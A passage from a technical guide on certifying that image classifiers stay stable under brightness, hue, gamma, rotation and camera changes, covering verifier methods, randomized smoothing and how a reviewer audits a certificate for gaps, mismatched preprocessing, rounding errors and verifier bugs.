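For a real classifier, the verifier computes one bound for each wrong class. It can discard a part of the range only where all of these bounds are positive, unless it treats each wrong class as a separate problem.

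#### Using the slanted edge itself

Replacing the unproved region with a box loses some precision, so Zhou and colleagues offer a second version, complete clipping, which recomputes the bounds of selected neurons using the slanted edge itself. For a single edge, this is equivalent to the fractional knapsack problem of filling a bag with the goods worth most for their weight, and sorting the inputs solves it exactly.

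They illustrate the difference with a network of two inputs and two neurons, for which the first attempt gives a lower bound of about −3.17. They then split on the first neuron and take the case where its input is at most zero. The smaller box raises the bound to −2 but still allows the first neuron's input to go up to 2, even though the split rules out positive values. Using the edge of the split itself keeps that input at or below zero, shows that the second neuron is also off, and raises the bound to 0, which is enough to prove the property.

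With one parameter, the two versions are equivalent, because what remains of an interval after one cut is also an interval. The version that needs less computation therefore loses nothing for a brightness or hue certificate.

#### Results on networks with few inputs

They tested clipping on three competition benchmarks whose networks have few inputs, using one RTX 4090 graphics processor. ACAS Xu is the family of aircraft networks described earlier, lsnc covers the stability of learned controllers, and nn4sys covers networks used inside computer systems. The table gives the number of pieces and the total time for the problems each version proved.

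| Benchmark | No clipping | Smaller boxes | With complete clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc | 142.3 million, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.33 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Complete clipping always needed the fewest pieces, reducing the number by 96% on lsnc. But it does more work on each piece, and on nn4sys it took 80% longer than no clipping. The smaller boxes saved time on all three benchmarks.

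Most of the gain on ACAS Xu came from a few difficult problems. On the easy ones, every version took about a second. One problem that α,β-CROWN could not finish within the time limit took 9.2 seconds with smaller boxes and 6.9 seconds with complete clipping. On another, smaller boxes reduced the time from 19.2 to 2.7 seconds. In total, clipping proved 139 ACAS Xu problems instead of 138, and it did not change the number proved on the other two benchmarks.

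The effect was larger on three control problems, each with a three-day limit. For a drone controller with six inputs, α,β-CROWN without clipping ran out of time. The proof took about 58 hours with smaller boxes and about 22 with complete clipping. Only complete clipping finished a harder version of the problem, which took 29 hours and 1.47 billion pieces.

None of these problems involves colour. A colour certificate has fewer inputs and usually a much larger network, so it needs fewer pieces, but each takes longer to bound. Avoiding a bounding run therefore saves more time, and clipping takes almost no time by comparison. How much clipping would save depends on how often a failed bound is still positive over part of its piece, because only that part can be cut away.

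### Reusing proofs between pieces

A verifier can reuse a proof by showing that a box of values at a middle layer is safe. Das and colleagues worked out when this saves time. Suppose a network has L layers and the safe box is at layer k. If a fraction ρ of the pieces fall inside the box, reuse saves a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the work. It saves time overall only if this is more than the work of building the box and checking every piece against it.

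For example, in a seven-layer network with a safe box after layer 3, reuse saves 0.6 × 4/7, or 34%, of the work if 60% of the pieces fall inside the box. With overheads of 5%, verification runs about 1.4 times as fast. If no piece falls inside the box, the overheads make verification 5% slower. More pieces usually fall inside a box placed after a later layer, but there is less work left to save. A box after layer 6 would save only 14% of the work even if 95% of the pieces fell inside it.

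The program FastCert estimates ρ before the main run by testing 200 sample problems for each image. It then chooses the layers and the number of safe boxes, or turns reuse off. The tests covered changes to a few pixels, with up to 75,000 problems per image. FastCert was faster than fixed reuse settings in 46 of 48 combinations of network, data and method, by a factor of 1.13 on average. At best, it was 2.1 times as fast as verification without reuse. Where reuse could not help, FastCert lost 1.6% on average, compared with 10.1% for the fixed settings.

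*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses earlier results in neuron splitting, where each subproblem fixes some ReLUs as on or off. If a verifier has shown that a combination of fixed ReLUs cannot lead to a failure anywhere in a brightness range, the same is true in every part of that range, so the verifier does not need to check that combination again after splitting the range.

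For a single colour parameter, safe boxes will probably save little work, because a hue certificate made of ten pieces has fewer proofs to share than FastCert uses for its estimate alone. Reuse is more promising with three parameters, where cutting each range into ten gives 1,000 pieces. Das and colleagues examined such combinations of rotation, contrast and brightness on handwritten digits and found few matches in the early layers and more in the later ones, as with pixel changes.

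## Transformations and networks that need another method

A transformation layer with splitting works well when a few ReLUs reproduce the change exactly and the verifier can bound the network quickly. Gamma correction and camera movement change pixel values along smooth curves, which a few ReLUs can't reproduce exactly. No formula describes how rain or dusk changes an image of a street. Some networks are also so large that each bounding run takes too long, or gives bounds too loose for splitting to tighten enough.

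For a smooth change, we can enclose the path of each pixel's value between straight lines. If no formula describes the change, we can use a trained generator network instead. For a very large network, we can certify a majority vote over randomly transformed copies of the photograph, but the certificate then applies to the vote and not to the original classifier.

### Straight lines around a curved path

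A verifier can work with two lines that enclose a pixel's path over the whole parameter range, just as it does with a ReLU, so it doesn't need the exact path. *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues, 2019) showed how to find such lines with the DeepG system.

1. Compute the pixel's value at a few parameter settings and find the line that stays below all of them with the smallest average gap.
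2. Between the samples, the pixel's value may fall below the line. Prove a limit on how far it can fall, using a bound on the slope and splitting the range where necessary.
3. Lower the line by that limit, which makes it a valid lower bound at every setting.

The program finds the upper line the same way and repeats the process for every pixel. DeepGO applied the same combination of samples and slope limits to the network's output. A limit on a pixel's slope is much easier to find than a limit on the output's slope, because it depends only on the photograph and the transformation.

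Gamma correction, a common brightness adjustment, illustrates the procedure. It raises every pixel value v to a power γ. Powers below 1 brighten the picture but leave pure black and white unchanged. Take the two-pixel image (0.4, 0.6) with γ from 0.25 to 1. The first pixel follows the curve 0.4^γ, and its values at γ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1 are 0.795, 0.632 and 0.4. The best line below these samples is about 0.865 − 0.465γ. It passes through the last two samples, but the curve lies below it between them.

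This violation is 0.865 − 0.465γ − 0.4^γ, and its slope is 0.916 · 0.4^γ − 0.465. The slope falls as γ rises, because 0.4^γ does, so it is steepest at one end of any interval. The violation anywhere in the interval is therefore at most its value at the midpoint plus half the interval's width times the absolute value of the steepest slope.

| Interval of γ | Violation at midpoint | Steepest slope | Proven limit |
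|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 1 | 0.010 | 0.264 | 0.109 |
| 0.625 to 1 | 0.012 | 0.098 | 0.031 |
| 0.625 to 0.8125 | 0.013 | 0.052 | 0.018 |

The violation only rises from 0.25 to 0.625 and only falls from 0.8125 to 1, so its highest values on these intervals are 0.010 at 0.625 and 0.012 at 0.8125. The program therefore doesn't have to split either interval. The limit for the whole range is 0.018, and lowering the line by that amount gives 0.847 − 0.465γ.

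For the second pixel, the proof needs an upper line. The curve 0.6^γ sags below the line joining its two ends, so that line, about 0.974 − 0.374γ, is valid as it stands. With a ReLU slope of α = 0.4, the margin is at least

0.85 − (0.974 − 0.374γ) + 0.8(0.847 − 0.465γ − 0.6) = 0.0736 + 0.002γ.

This proves that the margin is at least 0.074 over the whole range; the true minimum is about 0.098. A pixel box would fail because it contains the image (0.4, 0.88), whose margin is −0.03.

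A verifier that supports exponentials could enclose this curve without sampling, since v^γ equals exp(γ ln v). Sampling is more useful when a change consists of many operations in a row, because enclosing each one separately adds error. Balunović and colleagues found that, for shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, separate enclosures certified 14% of images and a single enclosure of the whole change certified 90%. For scaling by up to 4%, the figures were 23% and 75%.

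DeepG can also verify geometric changes combined with changes in brightness and contrast. It certified 71.4% of correctly classified Fashion-MNIST images for rotations up to 10°, contrast changes up to 2% and brightness offsets up to 0.01. For CIFAR-10, it certified 54.4% with 1° of rotation, 1% of scaling, 1% of contrast and a brightness offset of 0.001. That offset is a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so these certificates cover very little variation in lighting.

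### More lines, or more pieces

A single line on each side fits a sharply bent path badly. Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used two lines on each side in *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*. At each point, the lower bound is the larger of its two lines, and the upper bound is the smaller of its two. This helps most when the path has one sharp corner, because the region between the bounds must be convex and so cannot follow a path that wiggles.

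They tested the idea with VENUS, a complete verifier based on integer programming, running it once per image on a small network for handwritten digits. Double lines raised the share of 50 images verified from 20% to 48% for rotations up to 10°, and from 18% to 50% for shearing. The extra lines helped much less when the range was already split into pieces. For a combination of rotation and shearing on CIFAR-10, DeepG had certified 54.2% of images. VENUS certified 65.0% with single lines and 66.0% with double lines, so nearly all of the gain over DeepG came from the stronger verifier.

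Batten and colleagues preferred extra lines to extra pieces because each piece needs another run of a slow verifier. Faster bounds make extra pieces more practical. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) rebuilt DeepG so that a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once. The best line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could be moved closer. Their program, Super-DeepG, therefore tries each sample as the point of contact, computes the best slope there from a formula, and keeps the best result. It also replaces the gradual splitting in step 2 with a fixed grid of small intervals.

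For digits rotated by up to 30° in pieces of 1°, Super-DeepG certified 98% of 100 images in 0.40 seconds each. DeepG certified the same share but took 211 seconds per image. Part of this 526-fold speed-up comes from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older processor without graphics acceleration. With pieces of 6°, the double lines of Batten and colleagues certified 91% of images, against 86% for simple lines, but Batten and colleagues reported a time of 28 seconds per image. Using many narrow pieces with simple lines therefore certified more images in less time than using a few wide pieces with double lines.

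Super-DeepG also certified 18% of images from TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, for rotations up to 5° on a network with no special training for rotation. It runs as a custom first layer inside auto_LiRPA, the bound-propagation library behind α,β-CROWN. Someone could write a similar layer to certify gamma correction or a hue shift in the OkLCh colour space.

### When the camera moves

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, by engineers at Joby Aviation and Safe Intelligence, extends the double-line method to a camera that turns or shifts in three dimensions. It covers flat objects such as traffic signs and runways. Two views of a flat surface are related by a homography, a formula that gives each pixel's position in the original picture as a fraction. When the camera turns left or right, the numerator and denominator both contain the sine and cosine of the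 angle.

Step 2 requires a bound on the slope of this fraction. The engineers proved that the slope is steepest either at an end of the range or at one other angle, which they could calculate. The slope is unbounded where the denominator reaches zero, but in their tests this happened only at rotations of 72° or more, far outside the ranges they checked.

They also improved the program, which cut the time to compute the bounds for ordinary rotations up to 5° on CIFAR-10 from 910 to 99 seconds per image. The bounds became only slightly tighter, with the largest improvement, 7%, for 20° rotations.

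For camera turns of up to 5° to one side, the verifier certified 25% of digits, 7% of CIFAR-10 photographs and no traffic signs, although it ran out of time on many of the signs. On a classifier used to tell pilots whether the runway is visible, which had not been trained for robustness, it certified 16% of test images for camera shifts of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1°. An uncertified image may still be stable, because the verifier's linear bounds also include images that no camera movement produces. A landing aircraft moves far more than 10 cm, so these certificates do not come close to covering a real approach.

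### A generator in place of a formula

The cGAN competition benchmark and the SEVIN driving system, described earlier, replace the formula with a trained generator. Hanspal and Lomuscio used a related design for three-dimensional changes, attaching an encoder to the network and checking the property on the encoder's compact description of the image. The homography paper describes their method as very efficient but notes that it modifies the network being verified.

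Since such a proof covers only generated images, a small error in the generator can hide a failure. Suppose a generator has learned to brighten the two-pixel image but brightens the second pixel slightly too little, producing (0.4 + z, 0.6 + 0.9z) for z from 0 to 0.4. On the faulty variant of the classifier, the margin over these images is

0.19 − 0.9z + 2·ReLU(z − 0.2).

The margin's minimum over the generated images is 0.01, at z = 0.2, so a verifier would correctly prove the faulty classifier stable on all of them. But true brightening by 0.2 gives (0.6, 0.8), where the margin is −0.01. The generator instead produces (0.6, 0.78), whose second value is only five steps too low on the 0-to-255 scale.

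We can repair this by letting each pixel differ slightly from its generated value. An allowance of 0.02 on the second pixel is enough for the verifier to find the failure. In practice, we would choose the allowance by comparing generated pictures with real photographs. That comparison covers only finitely many examples, so the combined result is a proof about the generator plus a measurement of how closely its pictures match real ones.

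### Certifying a vote over random copies

Randomised smoothing works without bounding the network. We draw random parameter values, transform the photograph with each one, classify all the copies and take the most common answer. This procedure is itself a classifier, called the smoothed classifier. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) proves that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same for every change up to a certain size.

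Let the random parameter follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and let p be the probability that a random copy gets the correct answer.

1. Suppose someone has already changed the photograph by δ. If successive changes add up, a random copy of the changed photograph is a copy of the original with a total change drawn from a normal distribution with mean δ.
2. Call S the set of total changes for which the classifier is right. We know that S has probability p when the mean is 0, but we don't know where it lies.
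3. Moving the mean from 0 to a positive δ makes large values more likely and small values less likely. The worst case is therefore the one in which S contains only the smallest values, everything up to σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p.
4. After the move, this worst-case S has probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ), which is more than one half as long as δ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p).

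The same argument works for negative δ, so the certified range extends σΦ⁻¹(p) in both directions. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.95, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.645 and the range extends 0.33 each way.

The exact value of p is unknown, so the program estimates it from a finite number of copies and uses a lower limit that holds with a stated confidence. The number of copies therefore caps the range, even when the network classifies every copy correctly. If it classifies 100 out of 100 correctly, the lower limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.933, and the range is 1.5σ. With 100,000 out of 100,000, the range is 3.8σ.

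The certificate applies to the vote, which can be right where the original classifier is wrong. The faulty two-pixel variant fails for brightness offsets between 0.19 and 0.21. With σ = 0.2, a random offset lands there about 2.4% of the time, so p is about 0.976 and the vote is certified for offsets up to 0.39. That range includes 0.2, where the faulty network gives the wrong answer. The certificate is correct, because the failures are too rare to change the result of the vote, but it would mislead anyone who deployed the network without the voting.

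### Why the changes must add up

The first step of the derivation assumes that two successive changes equal one change by their sum. Hue shifts in HSL satisfy this exactly, because they leave each pixel's largest and smallest components unchanged. Gamma corrections also satisfy it if the parameter is ln γ, since raising v to the power a and then to the power b gives v^(ab). Values of ln γ from −0.33 to 0.33 correspond to powers from about 0.72 to 1.39.

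Brightness offsets add up only until a pixel is clipped. As shown earlier, an offset of 0.5 followed by one of −0.5 turns the two-pixel image into (0.4, 0.5). No single offset produces this result from the original, so the votes on the original contain no information about it. A classifier that is wrong exactly when the two pixels differ by less than 0.2 and neither is at its limit would classify every copy of the original correctly but misclassify about half the copies of the brightened image.

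Contrast adds a complication of its own. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *TSS*, write the combined change as e^k(x + b), without clipping. Applying it twice gives

e^k′(e^k(x + b) + b′) = e^(k+k′)(x + b + e^(−k)b′),

so the contrast parameters add up but the second offset shrinks or grows with the first contrast change. Li and colleagues correct for this by proving how much the vote can weaken when the spread of the random offsets changes by the same factor. If p is 0.99, raising the contrast by 20% lowers the usable value only to 0.988, while reducing it by 20% lowers it to 0.961.

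They trained networks on transformed copies and tested 500 images from each collection. Each certificate used 100,000 random copies and had a 0.1% chance of error. The table covers changes of up to 0.4 in either direction for brightness and 40% for contrast.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, unchanged images correct | 88.6% | 74.4% |
| Ordinary network, correct under brightness attack | 42.6% | 18.4% |
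| Smoothed network, certified for brightness | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Ordinary network, correct under attack on both | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Smoothed network, certified for both | 82.4% | 61.4% |

These are by far the largest brightness and contrast ranges certified on full-size ImageNet photographs in the work discussed here. But the transformations don't clip pixel values, which makes the task easier. An offset of 0.4 without clipping loses no information, and a network could undo it by subtracting the average brightness. In a stored photograph, the same offset would turn every value above 0.6 into 1 and erase the detail there. The certificates therefore cover stored photographs only when no pixel value is clipped.

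### Repairing changes that don't add up

Rotation has the same difficulty as clipping. Turning a picture by 15° twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 30° once, because each turn blends neighbouring pixels. Fischer and colleagues bound this blending error and then smooth the classifier a second time, with random noise on the pixels, so that it tolerates an error of that size. They certified rotations up to 30° for half of their test images from a restricted version of ImageNet.

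Fischer and colleagues also asked what a certificate means for a system in use, which may receive a photograph that someone has already changed. If successive changes add up to a single change of the same kind, a certificate computed for the received photograph also covers the unknown original, provided that the original lies within the certified range. If they don't, the program has to account for every original that could have produced the received photograph. Their method for this case takes more computation and gives weaker bounds. Most certificates for rotation, including DeepG's, start from a known original.

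Li and colleagues handle rotation by testing a finite set of angles. At each angle, they take a vote of the network's predictions on copies of the picture with random pixel noise. They then use a limit on how fast the picture changes with the angle to prove that every angle in between gives a picture close enough to a tested one. This certified 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 30.4% of ImageNet images for rotations up to 30°. *GSmooth* (2022) criticises both groups' methods as limited to simple changes with convenient mathematical properties. That is a little harsh on Li and colleagues' method, which they extend to any transformation that changes pixel values continuously.

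Clipped brightness is such a change. An offset that differs by d from a tested one moves each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by at most d, clipped or not, so the whole image moves by a distance of at most √3,072 · d, or about 55d. With pixel noise of σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99 at every test, the result of each vote holds within a distance of 0.58, so d can be up to about 0.0105. About 40 tested offsets would then cover the range from −0.4 to 0.4. Keeping p that high is difficult because strong pixel noise hides detail that the network needs.

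### A region shaped by similar photographs

Smoothing can also cover changes that have no formula. Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, take the 500 training images most similar to the input and measure the directions in which they differ. They add strong random noise in directions where these neighbours vary a lot and none where they don't vary. In effect, the neighbours define a simple linear generator.

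The certified region is an ellipsoid around the image. Its half-length in each direction is σΦ⁻¹(p) times the neighbours' standard deviation in that direction. If the neighbours of the two-pixel image have a standard deviation of 0.2 in the direction where both pixels change together and 0.02 in the direction where they change oppositely, then with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.95 the half-lengths are about 0.16 and 0.016. The first direction is a change in brightness, and its half-length allows an offset of about 0.12 on each pixel.

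Niazi and colleagues compared this noise with ordinary noise, which is equally strong in every direction. They ran each test on 100 images with 100 random copies per certificate. The table gives the share of correct and certified answers at σ = 0.5, or the share of pixels for the face-part task.

| Task | Ordinary noise | Noise shaped by neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Smile detection, CelebA | 45% | 92% |
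| Smile detection, CelebA-HQ | 50% | 93% |
| Labelling parts of faces | 26.9% | 84.3% |
| ImageNet classes, from a list of concepts | 0% | 63.8% |

The comparison is unequal because the shaped noise is weaker overall than ordinary noise at the same σ, since σ multiplies the neighbours' variation. Ordinary noise at σ = 0.5 hides the face, and the smile detector then output "no smile" every time. Niazi and colleagues acknowledge this difference and report that, in tests with noise of matched size, restricting the noise to the neighbours' directions was still an important part of the gain.

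The certificate also covers only a region with at most 500 directions, while even a small colour photograph has thousands of dimensions. A uniformly brightened copy lies inside that region only if the neighbours' differences combine to produce exactly that change, so the certificate cannot replace a brightness certificate. It also assumes that the noise stays fixed at the original image. A deployed system that looked up new neighbours for the changed photograph would use different noise, and the proof would not apply to its answer.

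### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | What the certificate covers | Strength | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour layer and splitting | Original classifier, exact formula | Proof | Photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, networks of up to 600,000 neurons |
| Lines around each pixel | Original classifier, any continuous formula | Proof | CIFAR-10 network of 558,000 neurons, rotations up to 2° |
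| Generator | Original classifier, generated images only | Proof | Pictures of up to 64 × 64 pixels |
| Smoothing over the parameter | Majority vote, changes that add up | 99.9% confidence | Full-size ImageNet networks |
| Noise shaped by neighbours | Majority vote with fixed noise, data-based region | 99.9% confidence | Face photographs and lists of ImageNet concepts |

The difference between proof and 99.9% confidence matters less than it may seem, because raising the confidence further shortens the certified range only slightly. When all 100,000 copies agree, reducing the chance of a false certificate from one in a thousand to one in a million shortens the range by about 5%.

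A bigger drawback of smoothing comes after certification, because the deployed system has to run the vote for every picture. With 100 copies per vote, a camera that takes 30 pictures a second would need 3,000 classifier runs a second. A small vote can also give the wrong answer inside the certified range, because the certificate covers the most probable answer, not the outcome of each vote. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.95, a change of 0.28 is within the certified range of 0.33, but the proof guarantees the correct class a probability of only about 60% there. In that worst case, the correct class would fail to win a majority in about 3% of votes of 100 copies.

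## Checking and reporting a certificate

All of these guarantees assume that nobody made a mistake in producing the certificate. The reviewer who accepts or rejects it may see only a table of proved ranges and the name of a verifier. With the verifier's log, the model file and a copy of the deployed software, the reviewer can find most mistakes without repeating the proof.

### Gaps between the pieces

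When there is only one parameter, the reviewer sorts the pieces by their lower ends and checks that each starts no later than the furthest point already covered. Suppose the log for the faulty two-pixel variant lists two pieces as verified, 0 to 0.18 and 0.22 to 0.4. Both entries are correct, but all the failures lie between 0.19 and 0.21, in the gap between the pieces.

Rounding errors can create much smaller gaps. A program that cuts a range into pieces 0.1 wide may compute each left end as a multiple of 0.1, then add 0.1 to get the right end. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.5 + 0.1 gives 0.6, but 6 × 0.1 gives 0.6000000000000001, so one piece ends just before the next begins. No 64-bit number lies in that gap, so it is unlikely to matter in practice, but the proof no longer covers every real value. The program can avoid this by storing one list of endpoints and using each shared endpoint for both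 neighbouring pieces.

Each piece also needs a "verified" result against every wrong class. If one run timed out, or someone checked only one randomly chosen class, the certificate is incomplete even when the intervals leave no gaps.

For hue, the reviewer should check how the log records ranges of shifts that include zero. A program that stores shifts from 0 to 6 may write the range from −0.2 to 0.2 as "5.8 to 0.2". Anyone who swaps the two numbers will wrongly conclude that the certificate covers almost the whole colour wheel. The reviewer should also test the layer, because each pixel's hue wraps around at a different shift. If the layer covers the full wheel, shifts of −3 and 3 must produce the same picture.

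Separate certificates for brightness and contrast do not guarantee stability when both change together. The original two-pixel classifier is stable for offsets from 0 to 0.04 with no contrast change, and for contrast from 0 to 0.4 with no offset. But at b = 0.04 and c = 0.4, the image is (0.6, 0.88) and the margin is −0.03. This failure is at the corner of the rectangle formed by the two parameter ranges, and neither certificate covers that corner.

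To check that the proved pieces cover a rectangle, the reviewer can add up their areas. If the pieces lie inside the rectangle without overlapping, the total must equal the rectangle's area. If they overlap, the reviewer can extend every edge across the rectangle to form a grid, and each cell must lie inside a proved piece. This check matters for a method like VeeP, whose squares leave an uneven edge.

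### A different picture or a different network

The transformation layer must produce the same numbers that the deployed software would pass to the classifier. To check this, the reviewer can run the layer and the software on the same photograph at a few hundred random parameter values and record the largest difference in any pixel. This adds to the tests suggested earlier, at zero and around the layer's corners. The comparison should use the numbers that enter the network's first layer, so that it includes resizing, rounding and rescaling.

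For a certificate about lighting, the model should brighten the picture before resizing it, but this order is easy to get wrong. Suppose the software shrinks a picture by averaging two neighbouring pixels with values 0.5 and 0.9. If the layer brightens the small picture by 0.2, the result is 0.9. If the light changes before the camera takes the picture, the two pixels become 0.7 and 1, because the second reaches its limit, and their average is 0.85. The difference is about 13 steps on the 0-to-255 scale. Averaging is a weighted sum, so it adds no error to the bounds.

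Some difference will remain, and the verifier can allow for it by adding a small extra range to every pixel, as it does for the camera's rounding. In the two-pixel example, an allowance of e lowers the smallest margin from 0.05 to 0.05 − 2e, so the proof holds for any allowance below 0.025, or about six steps. A random comparison may miss the largest difference, so working out the allowance from the code is safer.

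Seemingly cosmetic details can change a certified rate. For camera turns of up to 2.5°, *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* reports certifying 34% of CIFAR-10 photographs when the newly exposed areas were filled with black, and 42% when the pixels at the edge were repeated. The paper's validation is also a useful model for colour layers. It included comparing the slope formulas with differences measured along densely sampled pixel curves, writing unit tests for the changes to the verifier, and making the rewritten version of an earlier program match the original bit for bit before improving it.

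The weights also need checking. If someone compressed the network after the proof, or replaced its max-pooling layers to suit the verifier, the certificate applies to a different network from the one deployed. Comparing checksums of the certified and deployed files will reveal a change to the file, but not a change made when the deployment software converts the file on loading.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

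A proof over the real numbers may not hold for the program that runs, because the program rounds after almost every operation. This matters most when the margin is close to zero. Suppose the constant in the two-pixel margin is 0.80000001, so the smallest margin over the brightness range is 0.00000001. The answer is stable in exact arithmetic, but 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.00000006 apart. At b = 0.20000003, the calculation goes as follows.

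| Quantity | Exact arithmetic | 32-bit arithmetic, to 8 decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80000001 | 0.80000001 |
| Second pixel, 0.6 + b | 0.80000003 | 0.80000007 |
| ReLU(0.4 + b − 0.6) | 0.00000003 | 0 |
| Margin | 0.00000004 | −0.00000006 |

A program can give the wrong answer even though the proof is correct, partly because rounding errors depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 1 but comes to 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic when computed from left to right. Subtracting before adding the 1 gives the correct answer. The order depends on the graphics processor and software library, and can change with the number of images in a batch.

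The errors are usually tiny. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for false certificates from a verifier that works in exact arithmetic and certifies against independent pixel changes up to a given Euclidean distance. On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray found false certificates only for distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. With 16-bit arithmetic, the distances were between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances normally used for these classifiers, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search through 8-bit images found no false certificates.

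The result changed when Murray deliberately altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the verifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. The search refuted 24 of those certificates, along with 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates for the other two classifiers.

Szász and colleagues built networks for recognising handwritten digits that scored 98.11% in some computing environments and 0.11% in others, and none of the eight verifiers they tested reliably detected the hidden behaviour. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a verifier that ignores rounding guarantees nothing against a malicious network. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an ordinary 32-bit network with a comfortable margin, but a serious one at lower precision or when the weights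 come from an untrusted source.

The practical remedy is to require a lower bound well above the rounding error instead of just above zero. Running the network in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic at many settings gives an estimate of that error, but not a guaranteed limit. Murray's method gives a guaranteed limit and can check an image in milliseconds, but the published program covers only fully connected ReLU networks and independent changes to each pixel. Other tools may certify much less when they allow for rounding. GPUPoly, the verifier inside VeeP, certified almost nothing on four of Murray's five image models when it allowed for 32-bit rounding.

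#### Checking the program itself

One could also verify the network's actual code, including every rounding step. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on this task. They wrote 912 small C programs, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks, and mostly chose properties they already knew to be true or false. One program computes SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x increases in exact arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

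With 15 minutes of processor time per task, the tools answered 11% of the tasks correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no conclusion on the rest. Of the 225 wrong answers, 215 were false alarms and 10 were false claims of safety, all from PeSCo. On average, the tools solved 42% of the tasks about single layers. On the networks from the verification competition, which have 64 to 512 neurons, they solved 3% of the tasks in one group and none in the other. An image classifier with a colour layer is far larger than these networks, so the tools cannot yet replace a rounding allowance.

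### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers have bugs, like other programs. When Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, a tool they help to develop, on their benchmark, the 2022 and 2023 versions produced many false "safe" answers. A mistake in one of ESBMC's algorithms caused them, and nobody had noticed it until an earlier edition of the benchmark provided problems with known answers. After that, wrong answers fell from 295 to zero. The 2025 version gave ten, and the 2026 version gave none.

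The neural network verification competition catches errors mainly when tools disagree. If one tool reports "safe" and another reports a failure, the second must supply the failing input. The organisers run that input through the network themselves and ignore the output the tool reported. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore published a second set of results, in which they also accepted inputs that came within a millionth of a violation.

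Under this looser rule, 382 more of SobolBox's "safe" answers in the main track counted as wrong, along with 19 from NNV, 18 from CORA, 12 from NeuralSAT and 2 from PyRAT. α,β-CROWN's total did not change. Some of the overturned answers may be correct proofs with a tiny margin, but a margin that small is a poor reason to trust a deployed classifier.

Comparing tools' answers doesn't reveal a wrong "safe" answer when no tool can find the failure. *SoundnessBench*, the competition benchmark with planted failures, helps in that case. Every problem in the 2025 edition contains a failure, so a "safe" answer to any of them probably means a bug.

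A reviewer can plant a failure in the same way. Subtracting a constant from the correct class's score lowers the margin at every setting, and a large enough constant guarantees that some known setting fails. If the verifier still returns "safe", it has a bug. The faulty two-pixel variant is the original with 0.06 subtracted from that score.

Another test is to compare the verifier's numerical bounds with the classifier's actual outputs. If the log gives a lower bound of 0.07 for the original two-pixel range, running the classifier at b = 0.2 exposes the error, because the result is only 0.05. The classifier is still correct at that point, so this test can reveal a bug even on a range that contains no failures. Repeating the proof with a second verifier also helps, provided that the two don't share a bound-propagation library. Kaulen and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually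 require every "safe" answer to come with a proof that a separate program can check.

### When the proof fails

VeeP stops when it cannot verify a piece of its minimum width, 0.00001, on the assumption that the piece contains a failure. A failed proof does not show this, and Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen state it as an assumption in both their definition of a finished run and their theorem about VeeP's precision.

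The assumption can be false. Suppose the constant in the two-pixel margin is 0.800004, which makes the smallest margin 0.000004, and the verifier encloses each piece in a pixel box. For a piece from 0.2 to 0.20001, the lowest margin in the box is

0.200004 − 0.20001 = −0.000006.

The proof fails although every brightened image is classified correctly. Moving the piece slightly doesn't help, because no piece of this width can extend the proof past b = 0.200004. VeeP would stop there, halfway along an entirely safe range. Pieces narrower than 0.000004 would get past that point, and linear bounds with a transformation layer would verify the whole range at once.

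A report should call a setting unsafe only if it includes a failing image with its parameter value, and someone has confirmed the failure by running that image through the deployed software. When Manino and colleagues translated competition networks into C, they found that none of the known failing inputs still failed for 2 of 208 properties that the competition had listed as violated.

Published work does not always follow this rule. The homography paper treats its failure to certify any traffic-sign images as further evidence that those networks lack robustness. But the verifier timed out 178 times on those images, and loose bounds may explain the other failed proofs. The networks may well be fragile, but showing this would require transformed images that they misclassify.

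### What to report

A report should give the certified range and the attack bound together, because the interval between them is unresolved. If the certified range is larger, at least one of the two is wrong, and rerunning the failing image is the quickest way to find out which. When a search finds no failure, the report should list the settings tried.

The report should give the units and direction of both numbers, and the formula for the transformation. "Hue 0.3" could mean 18 degrees on the scale used here or 108 degrees in PyTorch. The report should also state the verifier's version, the number format, and the hardware and software on which the classifier will run.

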